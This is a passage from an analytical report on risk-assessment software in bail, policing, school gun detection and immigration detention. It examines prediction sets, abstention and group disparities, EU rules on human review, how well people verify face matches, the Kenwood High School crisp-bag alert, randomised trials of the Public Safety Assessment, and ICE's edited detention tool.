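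When violence is rare, a system can meet an overall coverage guarantee and still miss every violent person. If 3% of defendants are violent, a system that always predicts "not violent" is correct 97% of the time, which satisfies a 95% guarantee. A developer can instead require 90% coverage among violent people, so that nine in ten of them get a prediction set that includes "violent", but most harmless people might get such a set too. As the criminologist Andrew Wheeler explains in *Conformal Sets Part 2, Estimating Precision*, the method can control the share of true cases caught but not the share of flags that are correct.

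Berk's paper points out that when a set contains more than one outcome, the uncertainty matters only if it could change the decision. If the set contains "felony arrest" and "misdemeanour arrest", for example, and the court would make the same decision for both, it has no need to refer the case.

If a tool's probabilities are well calibrated, a court can do without prediction sets. *Optimal Decision-Making Based on Prediction Sets* (2026) notes that acting on calibrated probabilities gives the best average result. The three-action rule does this. Sets are more useful when nobody trusts the probabilities, but *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (2025) finds no clear account of how they affect people's decisions compared with other ways of presenting uncertainty.

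### Guarantees without outcomes

To calibrate any of these guarantees, a developer needs past cases with known outcomes, which courts have only for the people they released. *Confronting Label Indeterminacy in Automated Bail Decisions* (Steging and Zbiegień, 2026) examines this problem using 90,732 court cases from Pennsylvania and models that predict missed hearings. Only 0.01% of defendants who were denied bail missed a hearing, but that rate doesn't measure how many would have missed one if released.

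One study compared five ways of handling defendants whose detention had determined the outcome. A developer can keep the recorded outcome, assume they all would have missed court, leave them out, leave them out but give more weight to released defendants who resemble them, or assign them the outcomes of similar defendants who were released. Each approach relies on an assumption that nobody can verify. The choice of approach affected the models' predictions, sometimes more than the choice of model did.

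A guarantee of "95% certainty" calibrated on released defendants applies to people like them, but a judge also sees the people whom courts usually detain. Rava and Gang's guarantee still holds if the proportion of reoffenders changes, but not if their characteristics change. Judges' release decisions probably change both, since the reoffenders they release are likely to be those who seemed safe.

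### Who gets referred

A system can abstain more often for some groups than others, because its predictions are less certain for people who are poorly represented in its data. O'Neill and Costello found that in a standard dataset on American incomes, 37% of non-white people belonged to groups of 25 or fewer with identical recorded characteristics, compared with 9% of white people. A system that abstains when its confidence is low will abstain most often on these small groups. Their classifier uses evidence from the larger groups that contain a small one, so it doesn't abstain merely because a group is small.

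If defendants wait in custody for a review, a group that the software refers more often spends more time in jail. Suppose two groups of 1,000 defendants are equally dangerous, but the software refers 300 people from one and 150 from the other. If each person waits two days, the first group spends 300 more days in jail than the second, even if the reviewers make no mistakes.

People who do receive an answer can be worse off too. Jones, Sagawa and colleagues tested abstention on five image and text datasets in *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* (2020). Overall accuracy rose on all five as the software answered fewer cases, but the gains went mainly to groups that already had high accuracy. In a task about whether one sentence implies another, answering only half the cases raised accuracy from 77% to 95% for the second-worst group, but only from 65% to 75% for the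 worst.

In a task that classified hair colour in photographs, accuracy for the worst-performing group fell when the software withheld answers below a confidence threshold. The software had learned to rely on gender, which usually went along with hair colour in the photographs, so it made confident mistakes about people who did not fit the pattern. The threshold kept those mistakes and removed doubtful answers that might have been right. A risk tool could fail in the same way if it learned to treat a long record as a sign of danger and then assessed someone whose record mostly reflected heavy policing.

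When Jones and colleagues trained models to be about equally accurate for all groups before any abstention, abstaining improved accuracy for every group. That training requires data on each person's group, and the experiments did not involve criminal justice. Still, the results are a good reason to fix a tool's unequal accuracy before adding abstention.

*Conformal Prediction Sets Can Cause Disparate Impact* (Cresswell et al., 2025) reports a similar problem with conformal sets. In its experiments, giving human participants prediction sets could lead to unequal results between groups. Guaranteeing the same coverage for every group increased the inequality. One likely reason is that the software can reach the same coverage for a group it predicts badly only by giving that group larger, vaguer sets. Making the sets similar in size across groups reduced the inequality.

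### Showing the prediction with a warning

Sargeant and colleagues argue that abstention could be unlawful in Britain. Under the Equality Act 2010, a neutral rule that disadvantages people who share a characteristic such as race or sex can be indirect discrimination, unless it is a proportionate way to achieve a legitimate aim. If a system withholds uncertain predictions, some people get a decision informed by the software, while others, perhaps disproportionately women and people from ethnic minorities, depend on an official's unaided judgement. The agency would have to show that abstention reduces errors and that no less discriminatory method would work.

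They prefer what they call selective friction, in which the official sees every prediction and uncertain ones carry a yellow warning. Everyone then goes through the same process, and the official keeps whatever information the prediction contains. Under the three-action rule, this also spares people the wait for a separate review, because a judge who sees a warning can decide at the same hearing.

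Sargeant and colleagues' legal argument is plausible, but it is stronger for credit, their other example, than for detention. Losing access to an informative prediction is a disadvantage, but a defendant might benefit from the absence of a violence flag that is wrong 97% of the time, as in Kentucky, especially if judges give such flags too much weight. Sargeant and colleagues accept that the unaided human decision is the baseline in criminal justice, and that whether abstention hurts a defendant depends on how good the judge's own judgement is.

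Warnings can also fail or backfire. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consider COMPAS scores at sentencing if written warnings accompanied them. Sargeant and colleagues doubt that the warnings make judges more sceptical, because judges have little ability to evaluate such tools and the score they have seen can still anchor their decision. The researchers worry most that a judge who is warned not to rely on a low-risk prediction will impose a harsher sentence because of a stereotype.

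Judges would also soon stop noticing the warning if it appeared too often, and the 25% limits would require the software to mark four in five predictions as uncertain for a score like the Public Safety Assessment's. A warning would be more useful if it gave the reason for the uncertainty. A judge who saw "few similar cases" would have reason to look for more information, while one who saw "many similar cases, of which 30% were violent" would know that the estimate is sound and that more research into the same records is unlikely to help.

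*Unequal Uncertainty* uses hypothetical case studies and leaves open whether warnings lead to better decisions. It calls for research on whether officials override predictions that carry a warning more often for some groups than for others, and on whether better calibration within each group would make abstention less unequal. A court could study overrides by randomly assigning cases to a plain score, a score with a warning or no score. The results would show how the warning changed detention rates for each group.

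## Who must confirm a flag, and how flags get past the check

A warning beside a risk score helps only if the official who reads it has the time, knowledge and authority to disagree with the score. European Union (EU) law is meant to ensure this by requiring a person to decide before some automated outputs affect someone. But people often make mistakes when they check a machine's work, and even when they are right, the result may not reach the officers who act. In the Baltimore County crisp-bag case, for example, officials cancelled the gun alert within two minutes, but armed police still came.

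### What European law counts as a human decision

The basic rule for police is Article 11 of the Law Enforcement Directive, a 2016 data protection law. It forbids decisions based solely on automated processing if they have an adverse legal effect on someone or significantly affect them. A country can authorise such decisions by law, but it must then give the person at least the right to human intervention.

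Nearly every arrest involves a police officer, so the effect of Article 11 depends on how the word "solely" is interpreted. The EU's data protection authorities interpreted the same word in 2018, in guidelines on the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has a similar rule for businesses and most public bodies. They wrote that human review must be more than a token gesture, and that the reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision and must consider all the relevant data. Review by an officer who sees a name and a score, but not the two photographs, would fail that test.

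The EU's Court of Justice went further in *SCHUFA* (C-634/21), decided in December 2023. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, scored a loan applicant, and a lender then refused the loan. SCHUFA argued that the lender had made the decision. The Court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The German court had found that a low score led to a refusal in almost all cases. Under SCHUFA's argument, the applicant would have had no remedy, because the lender could not explain the score and SCHUFA would have owed no explanation.

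The ruling concerns the GDPR, which does not cover police work, but the wording of Article 11 is close enough for the reasoning to carry over. If officers detain 98 of every 100 people whom a tool flags, the tool may in effect be making the decision, even though an officer signs each order. High agreement does not prove this, since officers would also agree with a highly accurate tool. A court would need to know what officers did when the file gave them a reason to disagree.

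In *Ligue des droits humains* (C-817/19, June 2022), the EU Court of Justice described what a reviewer should do. Airlines send passengers' booking details to a national unit, whose software compares them with police databases and with criteria meant to pick out terrorists and serious criminals. EU law requires a person to review every match before the unit passes it on. The Court noted that in 2018 and 2019, reviewers found that at least five in six of the people identified had been wrongly matched.

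The Court accepted the system subject to strict conditions. Countries must give reviewers clear rules and objective criteria for testing a match. Where appropriate, the authorities must prefer the reviewer's result to the software's. The Court also ruled out self-learning software that changes its own criteria without human review, partly because people might then be unable to tell why it had flagged a passenger.

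Article 14 of the EU's AI Act of 2024 requires the maker of a high-risk system to build it so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, interpret its output, override it and stop it. The design must also help them stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. Article 26 requires the organisation using the system to assign this oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

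For remote biometric identification, such as searching a crowd for wanted faces, Article 14 requires at least two competent people to separately verify and confirm a match before anyone acts on it. This requirement does not apply to policing, migration, border control or asylum where it is disproportionate under EU or national law. A stadium looking for banned football fans would therefore need two people to confirm a match, but a police force looking for someone to arrest might need only one.

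The exception is easiest to defend for live cameras, because a wanted man could leave a station while an officer waits for a second opinion. It is hard to defend when a detective has weeks to study a still from a shop camera. As a minimum safeguard in both situations, the Act bars police from taking a decision with an adverse legal effect based solely on the system's output.

Article 5 bans the use of AI to predict, solely from profiling or personality traits, whether a person will commit a crime. Profiling means the automated use of personal data to evaluate someone. The ban does not cover software that supports a human assessment of someone's involvement in a crime, if that assessment already rests on objective, verifiable facts directly linked to criminal activity. An officer's approval of a prediction made only from someone's age, address and habits would not meet this condition, because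 it would add no such facts.

It is less clear whether the ban would cover a formula like the Public Safety Assessment, which uses official records of charges and convictions. If a tool assesses the risk of reoffending "not solely" by profiling, the Act classes it as high-risk and permits it under conditions. A formula that adds up fixed points might fall outside the Act's definition of AI.

The ban has applied since February 2025, but the duties in Articles 14 and 26, originally due in August 2026, do not apply yet. The Digital Omnibus, an amending law in force since 27 July 2026, moved the dates for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, as the National Law Review reported that month in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*. The earlier date covers uses such as biometrics and policing, and the later one covers AI built into regulated products. Until then, the rules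 come mainly from Article 11 and the Court's rulings.

All these rules assume that human reviewers catch errors. Sargeant and colleagues warn that reviewers may miss errors when they lack training, time or context, and that laws that depend on their review may then be inadequate.

### How well people check face matches

Experiments with faces support the warning. White, Dunn and colleagues (2015) tested people on a system that screens passport applications for fraud (*Error Rates in Users of Automatic Face Recognition Software*). The software searched a large database and returned a list of similar faces, and participants had to decide whether the applicant was among them. They were wrong more than half the time with adult faces and more than 60% of the time with children's faces.

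Passport officers who used the system in their daily work did no better than students. Specialist facial examiners, who had much more training and experience, beat both groups by 20 percentage points but were still wrong in roughly three cases out of ten. The task is hard because the software has already removed the faces that a person could easily reject.

The order of the list can also mislead the person checking it. Dror, Wertheim and colleagues (2012) tested this with fingerprints in *The Impact of Human–Technology Cooperation and Distributed Cognition in Forensic Science*. They inserted 3,680 computer-generated lists into the normal casework of 23 examiners and varied the position of the true match. Examiners were more likely to make a false identification near the top of a list, even when the matching print was further down. Faces may differ from fingerprints, but a police force could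 guard against the effect simply by shuffling the candidates and hiding their scores.

A reviewer who knows what someone else has concluded no longer judges independently. In *Human-Algorithm Teaming in Face Recognition* (2020), Howard, Rabbitt and Sirotin asked 376 volunteers to rate how similar pairs of faces were. Some volunteers saw a label with each pair stating that a computer or another person had already judged the faces to be the same or different. The labels moved ratings by a full step on the scale. They changed how much resemblance volunteers required before calling a pair a match, but did not make them worse at telling matching pairs from non-matching ones. Labels from a person had as much influence as labels from a computer, although the volunteers trusted people less.

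This makes "separately" the most important word in Article 14's two-person rule. If the second officer sees that a colleague has confirmed the match, much of the benefit of a second check may disappear.

In *Do Professional Facial Image Comparison Training Courses Work?*, Towler, Kemp and colleagues (2019) evaluated four professional courses. Courses lasting an hour or half a day produced no lasting improvement, though 93% of trainees believed they had improved. An afternoon of training may therefore raise detectives' confidence more than their accuracy. Three-day courses produced small improvements on some tests. The examiners' advantage may come from years of practice with expert colleagues, or from selecting people who were already good at the task.

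Independent judgements are more promising. In *Face Recognition Accuracy of Forensic Examiners, Superrecognizers, and Face Recognition Algorithms* (2018), Phillips, Yates and colleagues gave professionals and students 20 difficult pairs of faces to compare. Averaging the ratings of several people who had worked alone was more accurate than relying on one person's rating. Combining one examiner's rating with the best algorithm's worked better than combining two examiners' ratings, probably because people and software make different mistakes.

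Requiring two people to agree is stricter than averaging their judgments, but it rejects more correct matches. Suppose a checker confirms 80% of correct matches and 20% of wrong ones, a likelihood ratio of 4. If a second checker is equally good and makes independent mistakes, both will confirm 64% of correct matches and 4% of wrong ones, a ratio of 16.

In the Western Australian trial, 283 alerts were correct and 9 were wrong. Two such checkers would remove nearly all the wrong alerts, but they would also reject about 102 of the correct ones. An officer who can ask for a document or take a fingerprint has a better way to identify the 9 wrong ones.

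Two checkers help even less after a search of 200 million images, where the odds that a given match is the culprit were 1 to 200. Confirmation by both raises the odds to 16 to 200, a probability of about 7%. Even that is too high, because a stranger who fools the first checker will often fool the second. The two-person rule is worth having, but it can't replace the independent corroboration that was missing from the arrests of Lipps and Dillon.

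### The cancelled alert at Kenwood High School

On 20 October 2025, Taki Allen, aged 16, was waiting with three friends outside Kenwood High School in Baltimore County for a lift home from football practice. He had a bag of crisps. Shortly before 7:04 pm, Omnilert's software flagged what he was holding as a possible gun. According to the students' lawsuit, as described in *What is Omnilalert?* (Matthews, 2026), the software put the probability of a gun at 90%.

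Omnilert's own staff look at flagged images before passing them on. They thought this one closely resembled a gun and forwarded it at 7:04. The alert went to five people in the school system and ten in the police, according to The Banner, a local news outlet.

The people responsible for reviewing the alert did so quickly. By 7:06, two school safety officials and a police officer who worked with them had found no threat and cancelled it, according to the timeline in Baltimore County Public Schools' *October 28, 2025 Staff and Community Update* (2025). The system sent a cancellation notice to everyone who had received the alert.

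The school's principal had received the alert as a text message. She opened the link, watched the video and paused it to enlarge the image, but she did not notice the cancellation. At 7:17, she contacted the school resource officer, a police officer assigned to the school. The lawsuit says she sent him a screenshot from the original alert. School hours were over, so he called the local police station. Dispatchers sent officers at 7:21, according to the complaint as reported in IBTimes UK's *AI Flags Bag of Doritos as Gun, Sending Armed Police*, and the first arrived at 7:23.

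The warning became more definite as it was passed on. According to UA.News' *US students sue over AI weapon alert triggered by chips*, which summarises an Ars Technica article, the principal wrote that the object "might not" be a weapon. Six minutes later, the first officer was responding to a report of a suspicious person with a weapon. The officer would not have known from that report that software had raised the alarm or that three officials had dismissed it.

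At least six police cars came. The lawsuit alleges that officers, many with guns drawn, ordered all four teenagers to their knees, handcuffed them and searched them. CBS News' *Baltimore County students sue over AI system that mistook Doritos bag* reports that police detained four and searched one. The complaint also alleges that the officers had the picture of Allen but did not look at it before drawing their guns, according to WMAR-2 News' *Students sue Baltimore County schools, police*. The students filed the suit on 17 November 2026 against Omnilert, the county, the school board and several officials, and no court has ruled on it.

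### What the inspector general found

After an investigation, Maryland's Inspector General for Education reported that Omnilert's staff filtered out 96% of the objects that the software first flagged. Of the alerts they forwarded to the district between November 2023 and November 2025, fewer than 1% required notifying the police. At these rates, 10,000 initial flags would produce 400 alerts to the district, fewer than four of which would require notifying the police.

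The lawsuit describes this as a false positive rate above 99%. Matthews points out that this figure overstates how often the software misidentified an object, because some alerts concerned replica weapons or things that deserved a closer look. Sending armed police to a student with a replica would still be a mistake, since the student usually poses no threat, but the software would have correctly detected an object that looked like a gun.

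Many false alerts are tolerable when three officials can dismiss each in two minutes, but not when armed police respond before anyone has confirmed the alert.

The inspector general also found no racial bias, reasoning that the software detects objects and does not factor in race. The position and angle of Allen's hand had triggered the flag, along with the reflective bag. Allen's grandfather still believes race played a part and questions whether the principal would have raised the alarm about white students.

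The inspector general's reasoning does not fully answer him. Software that never receives a person's race can still make more mistakes about some groups than others, for example if dark objects are harder to distinguish against dark skin in poor light. Comparing false alerts by race would test this, but the findings The Banner reported include no such comparison. Testing the software also could not show how the principal or the police would have treated other students.

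### Whether the system worked as designed

Omnilert and the district maintained that the technology had worked as intended. In a statement on the lawsuit, Omnilert apologised for what the students went through and said that "a canceled alert must stay canceled". It added that the software sends anything that might be a firearm to reviewers because missing a real gun is the worst outcome. Police said in 2025 that their officers had acted proportionately on the information they had.

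The claim that the system worked as intended is fair for the detection and the review, but the design also determined who received the alert and when. According to the complaint, the district had set the system to notify administrators and police as soon as Omnilert's staff approved an alert, before the district's own reviewers had seen it. The administrators and police then received the cancellation as a second message, which they could miss.

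Baltimore County Public Schools said staff outside the safety department receive alerts only "for awareness purposes". A principal who learns that someone may have a gun outside her school is unlikely to treat the alert as background information. The rules were unclear even to the district's spokesperson, who first said the principal had followed protocol by calling the resource officer. Within days, the spokesperson said administrators are expected to work with the central security office, according to The Banner's *Baltimore County school gun detection system mistook a bag of chips*.

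The principal told investigators that she had tried to reach safety staff, and that she noticed the cancellation only after police told her they had cleared the grounds. The inspector general found that zooming in on a phone could cause a user to overlook the cancellation. Examining the picture closely may therefore have made her more likely to miss that her colleagues had already dismissed it.

The Banner reported that Julian Jones, a county councilman and former fire chief, said very bad events have "multiple failure points". At Kenwood, the cancellation could have stopped the response at several points. The principal could have seen it, the resource officer could have asked about it, or one of the ten police recipients could have told the dispatcher. None of them had to check before passing the alert on. The review was correct, but people who had already seen the picture did not have to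 follow it.

### Making a cancellation bind

The district retrained administrators and police in November 2025 and accepted the inspector general's recommendations, which were to reconsider how many people receive alerts, have everyone use Omnilert's app instead of text messages, and hold training twice a year. The district said that principals had received training before the system went live, but it could not produce attendance records.

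Better training would help, but only if a frightened person remembers the procedure. Changes to the system itself could have stopped the chain of events even if everyone had forgotten their training.

| Change | Likely effect at Kenwood | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Hold each alert until the district's reviewers confirm it | The principal never receives it | Costs time if the gun is real, and fails if no reviewer answers |
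| Mark the picture and video "cancelled" | The principal sees the mark when she opens the link | Does not change screenshots that people took earlier |
| Make every recipient acknowledge a cancellation | The safety office notices that she has not replied and phones her | Becomes a reflex if alerts are frequent |
| Give one office sole authority to request police on an alert | The resource officer calls that office first | Needs someone on duty whenever the cameras are on |
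| Log cancellations in the police dispatch system | The dispatcher sees at 7:21 that reviewers have dismissed the alert | Works only if the dispatcher knows the call came from an alert |

Holding the alert is the simplest of these and would probably have prevented the whole episode. It would delay the warning when the gun is real, by about two minutes in a case like Kenwood. The early copy sent to the principal saved no time there, since she did not call anyone until 13 minutes after the alert. A held alert needs a fallback in case the reviewers are asleep or busy. If none responds within, say, a minute, the system could send the alert, labelled as unreviewed, to a second office and then to the principal, while the school locks its outer doors.

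How well acknowledgements work depends on how many people have to make them. A lawyer for the students told WMAR-2 News that the county has 12 false positives a day. Across 165 schools, that is about one alert per school every two weeks, and the district could reasonably ask a principal to confirm that often. A police officer who received every alert in the county would have to confirm a dozen cancellations a day and would soon do it without reading them. The district should therefore cut the list of recipients first.

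Cancellations also have to reach the people outside the school system who received the alert. Once police are involved, the district loses control over the notifications, according to WMAR-2 News' *State officials say AI system didn't discriminate based on color*. In the Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law's *Omnilert*, the students' lawyers recommend that cancellations enter the dispatch system automatically and that dispatchers check an alert's status before sending anyone. Dispatchers should also tell officers when a call began with an AI alert. This takes almost no effort, and had the officers known this, they might have looked at the picture before they drew their guns.

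If reviewers mistake a real pistol for a phone and cancel the alert, a rule against reopening it would cause the gun to be missed. The Lawyers' Committee would allow designated reviewers to override a cancellation if they agree to. That rule is sensible for people who, like the principal, have only the same picture to go on. Someone who sees a gun in person has new evidence and should call the police at once, whatever the system shows. A dispatcher can tell the two situations apart by asking whether the caller saw the weapon or an alert about it.

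## What happens when officials are given a recommendation

The reviewers at Kenwood High School could see that Taki Allen was holding a bag of crisps, but a judge has no such way to check a risk score. Whether a judge agrees with the tool also shows little about its influence, because a judge who agrees might have made the same decision without it, and one who disagrees may be correcting an error or making one. To measure a recommendation's effect, researchers have to compare cases in which officials received it with similar cases in which they did not.

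### A simulation of bail in New York City

Much of the early optimism about risk tools came from *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2018). The researchers trained a model on past bail cases from New York City to predict whether a released defendant would miss a court date, the risk judges had to consider under state law. They then simulated courts that detained people strictly in order of predicted risk. These courts could have cut missed court dates by up to 24.7% without detaining more people, or detained up to 41.9% fewer people without increasing missed court dates.

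Real judges released almost half of the riskiest 1% of defendants, and 56% of those released missed a hearing. Kleinberg and colleagues concluded that judges were treating noise as a signal. In the simulation, all categories of crime fell, including violent crime, and courts could achieve this while jailing a smaller share of Black and Hispanic defendants. Missed hearings are far more common than violent felonies, so these results don't conflict with the poor record of violence flags.

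The researchers knew how defendants behaved only if a judge released them. They partly got around this by comparing lenient judges with strict ones, assuming both saw similar cases. Starting with the people whom lenient judges had released, they let the model choose whom else to jail. Following the model's choices, strict judges could have prevented as many missed hearings while jailing fewer than half as many extra people. The headline figures depend on the stronger assumption that detained defendants would have behaved like released defendants with similar records. If a judge jailed someone for a reason missing from the records, the simulation could underestimate that person's risk.

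It also assumed that courts would always follow the model's recommendations. In practice, a judge reads the recommendation and then decides. Two randomized trials of the Public Safety Assessment (PSA) show how much difference that makes.

### Trials in Wisconsin and Utah

Researchers ran the first trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, assigning cases over 30 months from 2017 to 2019. At a defendant's first hearing, a judge chose between cash bail and a signature bond, which requires no deposit. In a random half of cases, the judge also saw the PSA scores and a recommendation based on the county's own table. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) reports interim results from 1,891 first arrests, about 40% of the cases enrolled.

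Imai and colleagues ran the second trial in four Utah counties and analysed 9,855 first arrests. Judges there made the initial decision on paper, without hearing from the defendant or any lawyer. They read the charges, a paragraph or two from the arresting officer and whatever criminal history they chose to look up. For a random half of defendants, they also saw the PSA.

The table gives the results as percentages of all cases, calculated from the published counts. "Release" means the judge required no cash bail. Another authority may still want a released person held, and some people who must post bail can pay it and go free.

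| | Wisconsin | Utah |
|---|---|---|
| Tool recommended release | 64% | 65% |
| Judge released, without seeing the tool | 75% | 18% |
| Judge released, after seeing the tool | 74% | 24% |
| Judge's decision matched the tool, without seeing it | 70% | 42% |
| Judge's decision matched the tool, after seeing it | 76% | 48% |

The tool recommended release about equally often in both places, so its recommendations were harsher than the Wisconsin judge's decisions and far more lenient than the Utah judges' decisions. In each trial, seeing the recommendation raised agreement with it by about 6 percentage points. The margin of error for Wisconsin is about 4 points either way.

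Yet only Utah's release rate changed. The Wisconsin judge had disagreed with the tool in both directions, so following it more closely meant more bail for some people and less for others, which nearly cancelled out. In Utah, when judges disagreed with the tool, they had almost always set bail where it recommended release. Releases there rose by about 5 percentage points, which is too large a rise to be chance in a sample of that size.

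These averages can hide differences between groups. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) describes an analysis of the Wisconsin trial in which seeing the tool's output had a negligible effect overall but led to more lenient decisions for women.

### Whether the decisions improved

To measure improvement, the Wisconsin researchers had to count needless bail, although nobody can observe how someone required to post bail would have behaved without it. Because defendants were randomly assigned to groups, the researchers could calculate the change in needless bail without knowing who received it. Suppose two randomly formed groups of 1,000 defendants each include about 750 people who would commit no new crime if released without bail. If the judge releases 20 more of these people without bail in one group than in the other, the judge must have set bail for about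 20 fewer of them in that group.

By this measure, showing the tool to the judge made no statistically significant difference to needless bail, misses or total errors. The result was the same for missed hearings, new crimes and new violent crimes. Ben-Michael and colleagues describe the estimates as relatively precise, so a large benefit is unlikely, though a small one is possible.

The researchers also compared the judge with the tool acting alone. The tool did not decide any cases in the trial, so they could only calculate a range of possible results. Even so, the tool alone would clearly have imposed more needless bail than the judge, without a significant reduction in misses.

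Whether the judge or the tool is better depends on how much weight each kind of error gets. For violent crime, the judge was clearly better if needless bail is at least 0.35 times as bad as a miss. For missed hearings, that threshold rose to 1.63. The tool was not clearly better at any ratio tested, from 0.01 to 100. But for someone who thinks a violent crime is twenty times as bad as needless bail, the data do not show which is better.

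This comparison is less damaging to the PSA than it looks. The recommendation is based on three risks together, but the analysis checks it against one at a time, so recommending bail for a man who was likely to miss court counts as an error in the violence analysis. Police made a new violent arrest in 5% of cases, while the tool recommended bail in about 36%. If 5% is close to the true rate of violence, at least 31% of all cases had to count as false alarms, however well the scores ranked people. County officials could have reduced that number by making their table more lenient.

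The researchers also gave the same inputs to Llama 3, a language model released in 2024, and asked it to decide. It too was harsher than the judge and made more errors. Current models are far more capable, so this result is weak evidence of how they would do.

In Utah, the researchers had everything the judges had read, including the officers' statements, so they could compare similar cases with different decisions. They scored decisions with a formula that penalised cash bail, and added a further penalty, which they call regret, for imposing bail on someone who would have behaved well without it. They varied both penalties. The larger the penalty for bail itself, the more often judges who saw the tool did clearly better than judges who didn't. A little regret usually strengthened this result, but more regret did not keep strengthening it, partly because the formula also penalised releasing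 people whose offences bail would have prevented. When the penalty for bail itself was smaller, the data more often favoured unaided judges or did not show which group did better.

Someone who cares a lot about avoiding needless bail would therefore prefer the unaided judge to the tool alone in Wisconsin, and judges who see the tool to unaided judges in Utah. Both are the more lenient option, so the preference is weak evidence of whether people or software predict better.

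Utah's raw re-arrest figures suggest that both the judges and the tool had useful information. Among people released by judges who had not seen the tool's recommendation, police arrested or cited 9.8% for a new offence within two years if the tool had also recommended release, and 17.4% if it had not. So the tool's recommendations distinguished safer defendants from riskier ones even among people the judges had released. But among people the tool recommended releasing, the figure was 14.0% for those whom these judges required to post bail, compared with 9.8% for those they released. Either the judges had noticed something the tool missed, or bail itself led to more offending, and these figures can't show which.

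### What overrides add

An override helps when the official has important information that the tool lacks. In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) found that 90% of the bail judges they studied did worse than an algorithm when they overrode it, and that most of these judges' overrides were no better than random. The other 10% did better than the algorithm on both accuracy and fairness.

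Angelova and colleagues found suggestive evidence that the successful judges made more use of relevant information the algorithm lacked and reacted less to striking events. For example, a judge has reason to adjust the score after learning that a defendant has just lost his home, but not because a murder was in last week's news.

This result is compatible with the Wisconsin trial, in which the unaided judge did better than the tool alone. That trial evaluated a county's whole set of recommendations, including how harsh they were. Angelova and colleagues mainly examined whether judges picked the right people when they departed from an algorithm's recommendations. A judge can be wise to reject a harsh set of recommendations in general and still be poor at choosing the exceptions. The Wisconsin researchers also found no sign that seeing the tool's recommendations made the judge better at overriding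 them correctly.

Similarly, in the earlier face-matching experiments reviewed in *Understanding the influence of design-related factors on human–AI teaming*, people who saw an AI system's answer never became more accurate than the system alone. Phillips and colleagues got better results by averaging ratings that people and software had made separately.

*Man and machine*, the 2026 review by Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, concludes that risk tools have so far had at most modest effects on pretrial and sentencing decisions. Judges often override them, and there is little evidence on when overriding helps. The review is not exhaustive and relies mostly on American studies, but the two PSA trials fit its conclusion.

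A modest average effect can still matter to individuals. The review found only one machine-learning tool in actual use, a random forest that forecasts crime for Pennsylvania's parole board. The forecasts apparently changed which prisoners the board released without changing the overall parole rate, and re-arrests seem to have fallen. Some effects are larger. After one big Texas county adopted a risk score, judges released more people without cash bail, and violent re-arrests did not increase.

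### The immigration agency's risk tool

In January 2013, US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) introduced software nationwide, called the Risk Classification Assessment, to help officers decide whether to detain people while the government tries to deport them. According to *Injustice and the Disappearance of Discretionary Detention under Trump* (Koulish and Evans, 2020), an officer entered information from databases and an interview, and the software rated the person's danger to the public and risk of flight as low, medium or high. It then recommended detention without bond, detention with the chance of release on bond (a cash deposit), release, or referral to a supervisor.

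The officer had to agree with the recommendation or give reasons for disagreeing. A supervisor then made the final decision. The law required detention for some people, including many with certain criminal convictions, regardless of their risk.

The Obama administration hoped the tool would nudge officers to detain fewer people. In *The Human Factor*, Koulish and Calvo (2019) examined 1.4 million cases from 2012 to 2016 and found that officers objected more often to low-risk ratings than to high-risk ones. The agency edited the software in response, to reduce these objections, and used 19 versions in that period. Officers therefore influenced the recommendations as well as being influenced by them. Evans and Koulish (2020), the first outside researchers to obtain the algorithm, argue in *Manipulating Risk* that political preferences drove its recommendations more than risk did.

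The agency also removed options from the software. In New York's records, the last recommendation to set a bond was on 13 February 2015, and the last reliable recommendation to release someone was on 5 June 2017. After that, the software could only recommend detention or refer the case to a supervisor.

The Department of Homeland Security confirmed the second change in a statement quoted in Government Executive's *Border Agents Hacked Their 'Risk Assessment' System To Recommend Detention* (2018). It said it had removed "release" to align the agency's work with President Trump's executive order on immigration enforcement. A statement quoted in Vice's *ICE Modified Its Risk Assessment Software So It Automatically Recommends Detention* said the tool could still recommend bond. In New York, the tool recommended bond in none of the 11,185 cases after February 2015.

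According to a statement reported by the ABA Journal, ICE officers always make the final custody decision. If they had judged each case independently, removing an option from the software would have changed little.

### Hausman's study

Hausman (2025), in *Risk Assessment as Policy in Immigration Detention Decisions*, tested this by comparing decisions made shortly before 5 June 2017 with decisions made shortly after, a method called regression discontinuity in time. The mix of people arrested and officers' attitudes would normally change gradually, so a sudden jump on that date probably came from the software. The main weakness of this method is that something else, such as an instruction to officers, may have changed on the same day.

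Releases, including releases on bond, fell from around 10% of decisions to around 5%. Officers became only slightly more willing to override a recommendation to detain, even though such recommendations had become much more common. Supervisors also became more likely to overrule officers who ordered a release.

Removing "release" may not explain the whole drop. The agency cut referrals to supervisors by two-thirds at the same time, so the software began recommending detention in more than nine in ten cases. Hausman notes that he could not separate the effect of the new recommendations from that of changes to the flight-risk scores. The study is strong evidence that the update as a whole increased detention, but it doesn't show how much each part contributed.

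Before the update, officers had rejected well over half of the recommendations to release someone. It may seem odd that removing advice they usually rejected could have such an effect. But suppose the software recommends release for 100 people and officers reject 60 of those recommendations. The other 40 go free. If the software recommends detention for the same 100 people and officers override it once, only one goes free. (These numbers are invented, but they match the pattern that Hausman found.)

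### Low-risk people in New York

Hausman had earlier analysed the New York office's records on behalf of detainees who were suing the agency. The *Declaration of David Hausman* (2020) was evidence for their side, and he had previously worked for the ACLU, but the figures come from the agency's own data. The table covers people whom the software rated low risk for both danger and flight.

| | January 2013 to 5 June 2017 | 6 June 2017 to September 2019 |
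|---|---|---|
| Low-risk people | 874 | 322 |
| Software recommended release | 599 (69%) | 0 |
| Released | 348 (40%) | 9 (3%) |
| Eligible for release on bond | 61 (7%) | 3 (1%) |
| Detained without bond | 465 (53%) | 310 (96%) |

In 2018, after the change, the software referred 144 of the 163 low-risk cases to a supervisor instead of recommending detention. The office detained 158 of the 163 people without bond, so supervisors released at most five of the 144 people referred to them.

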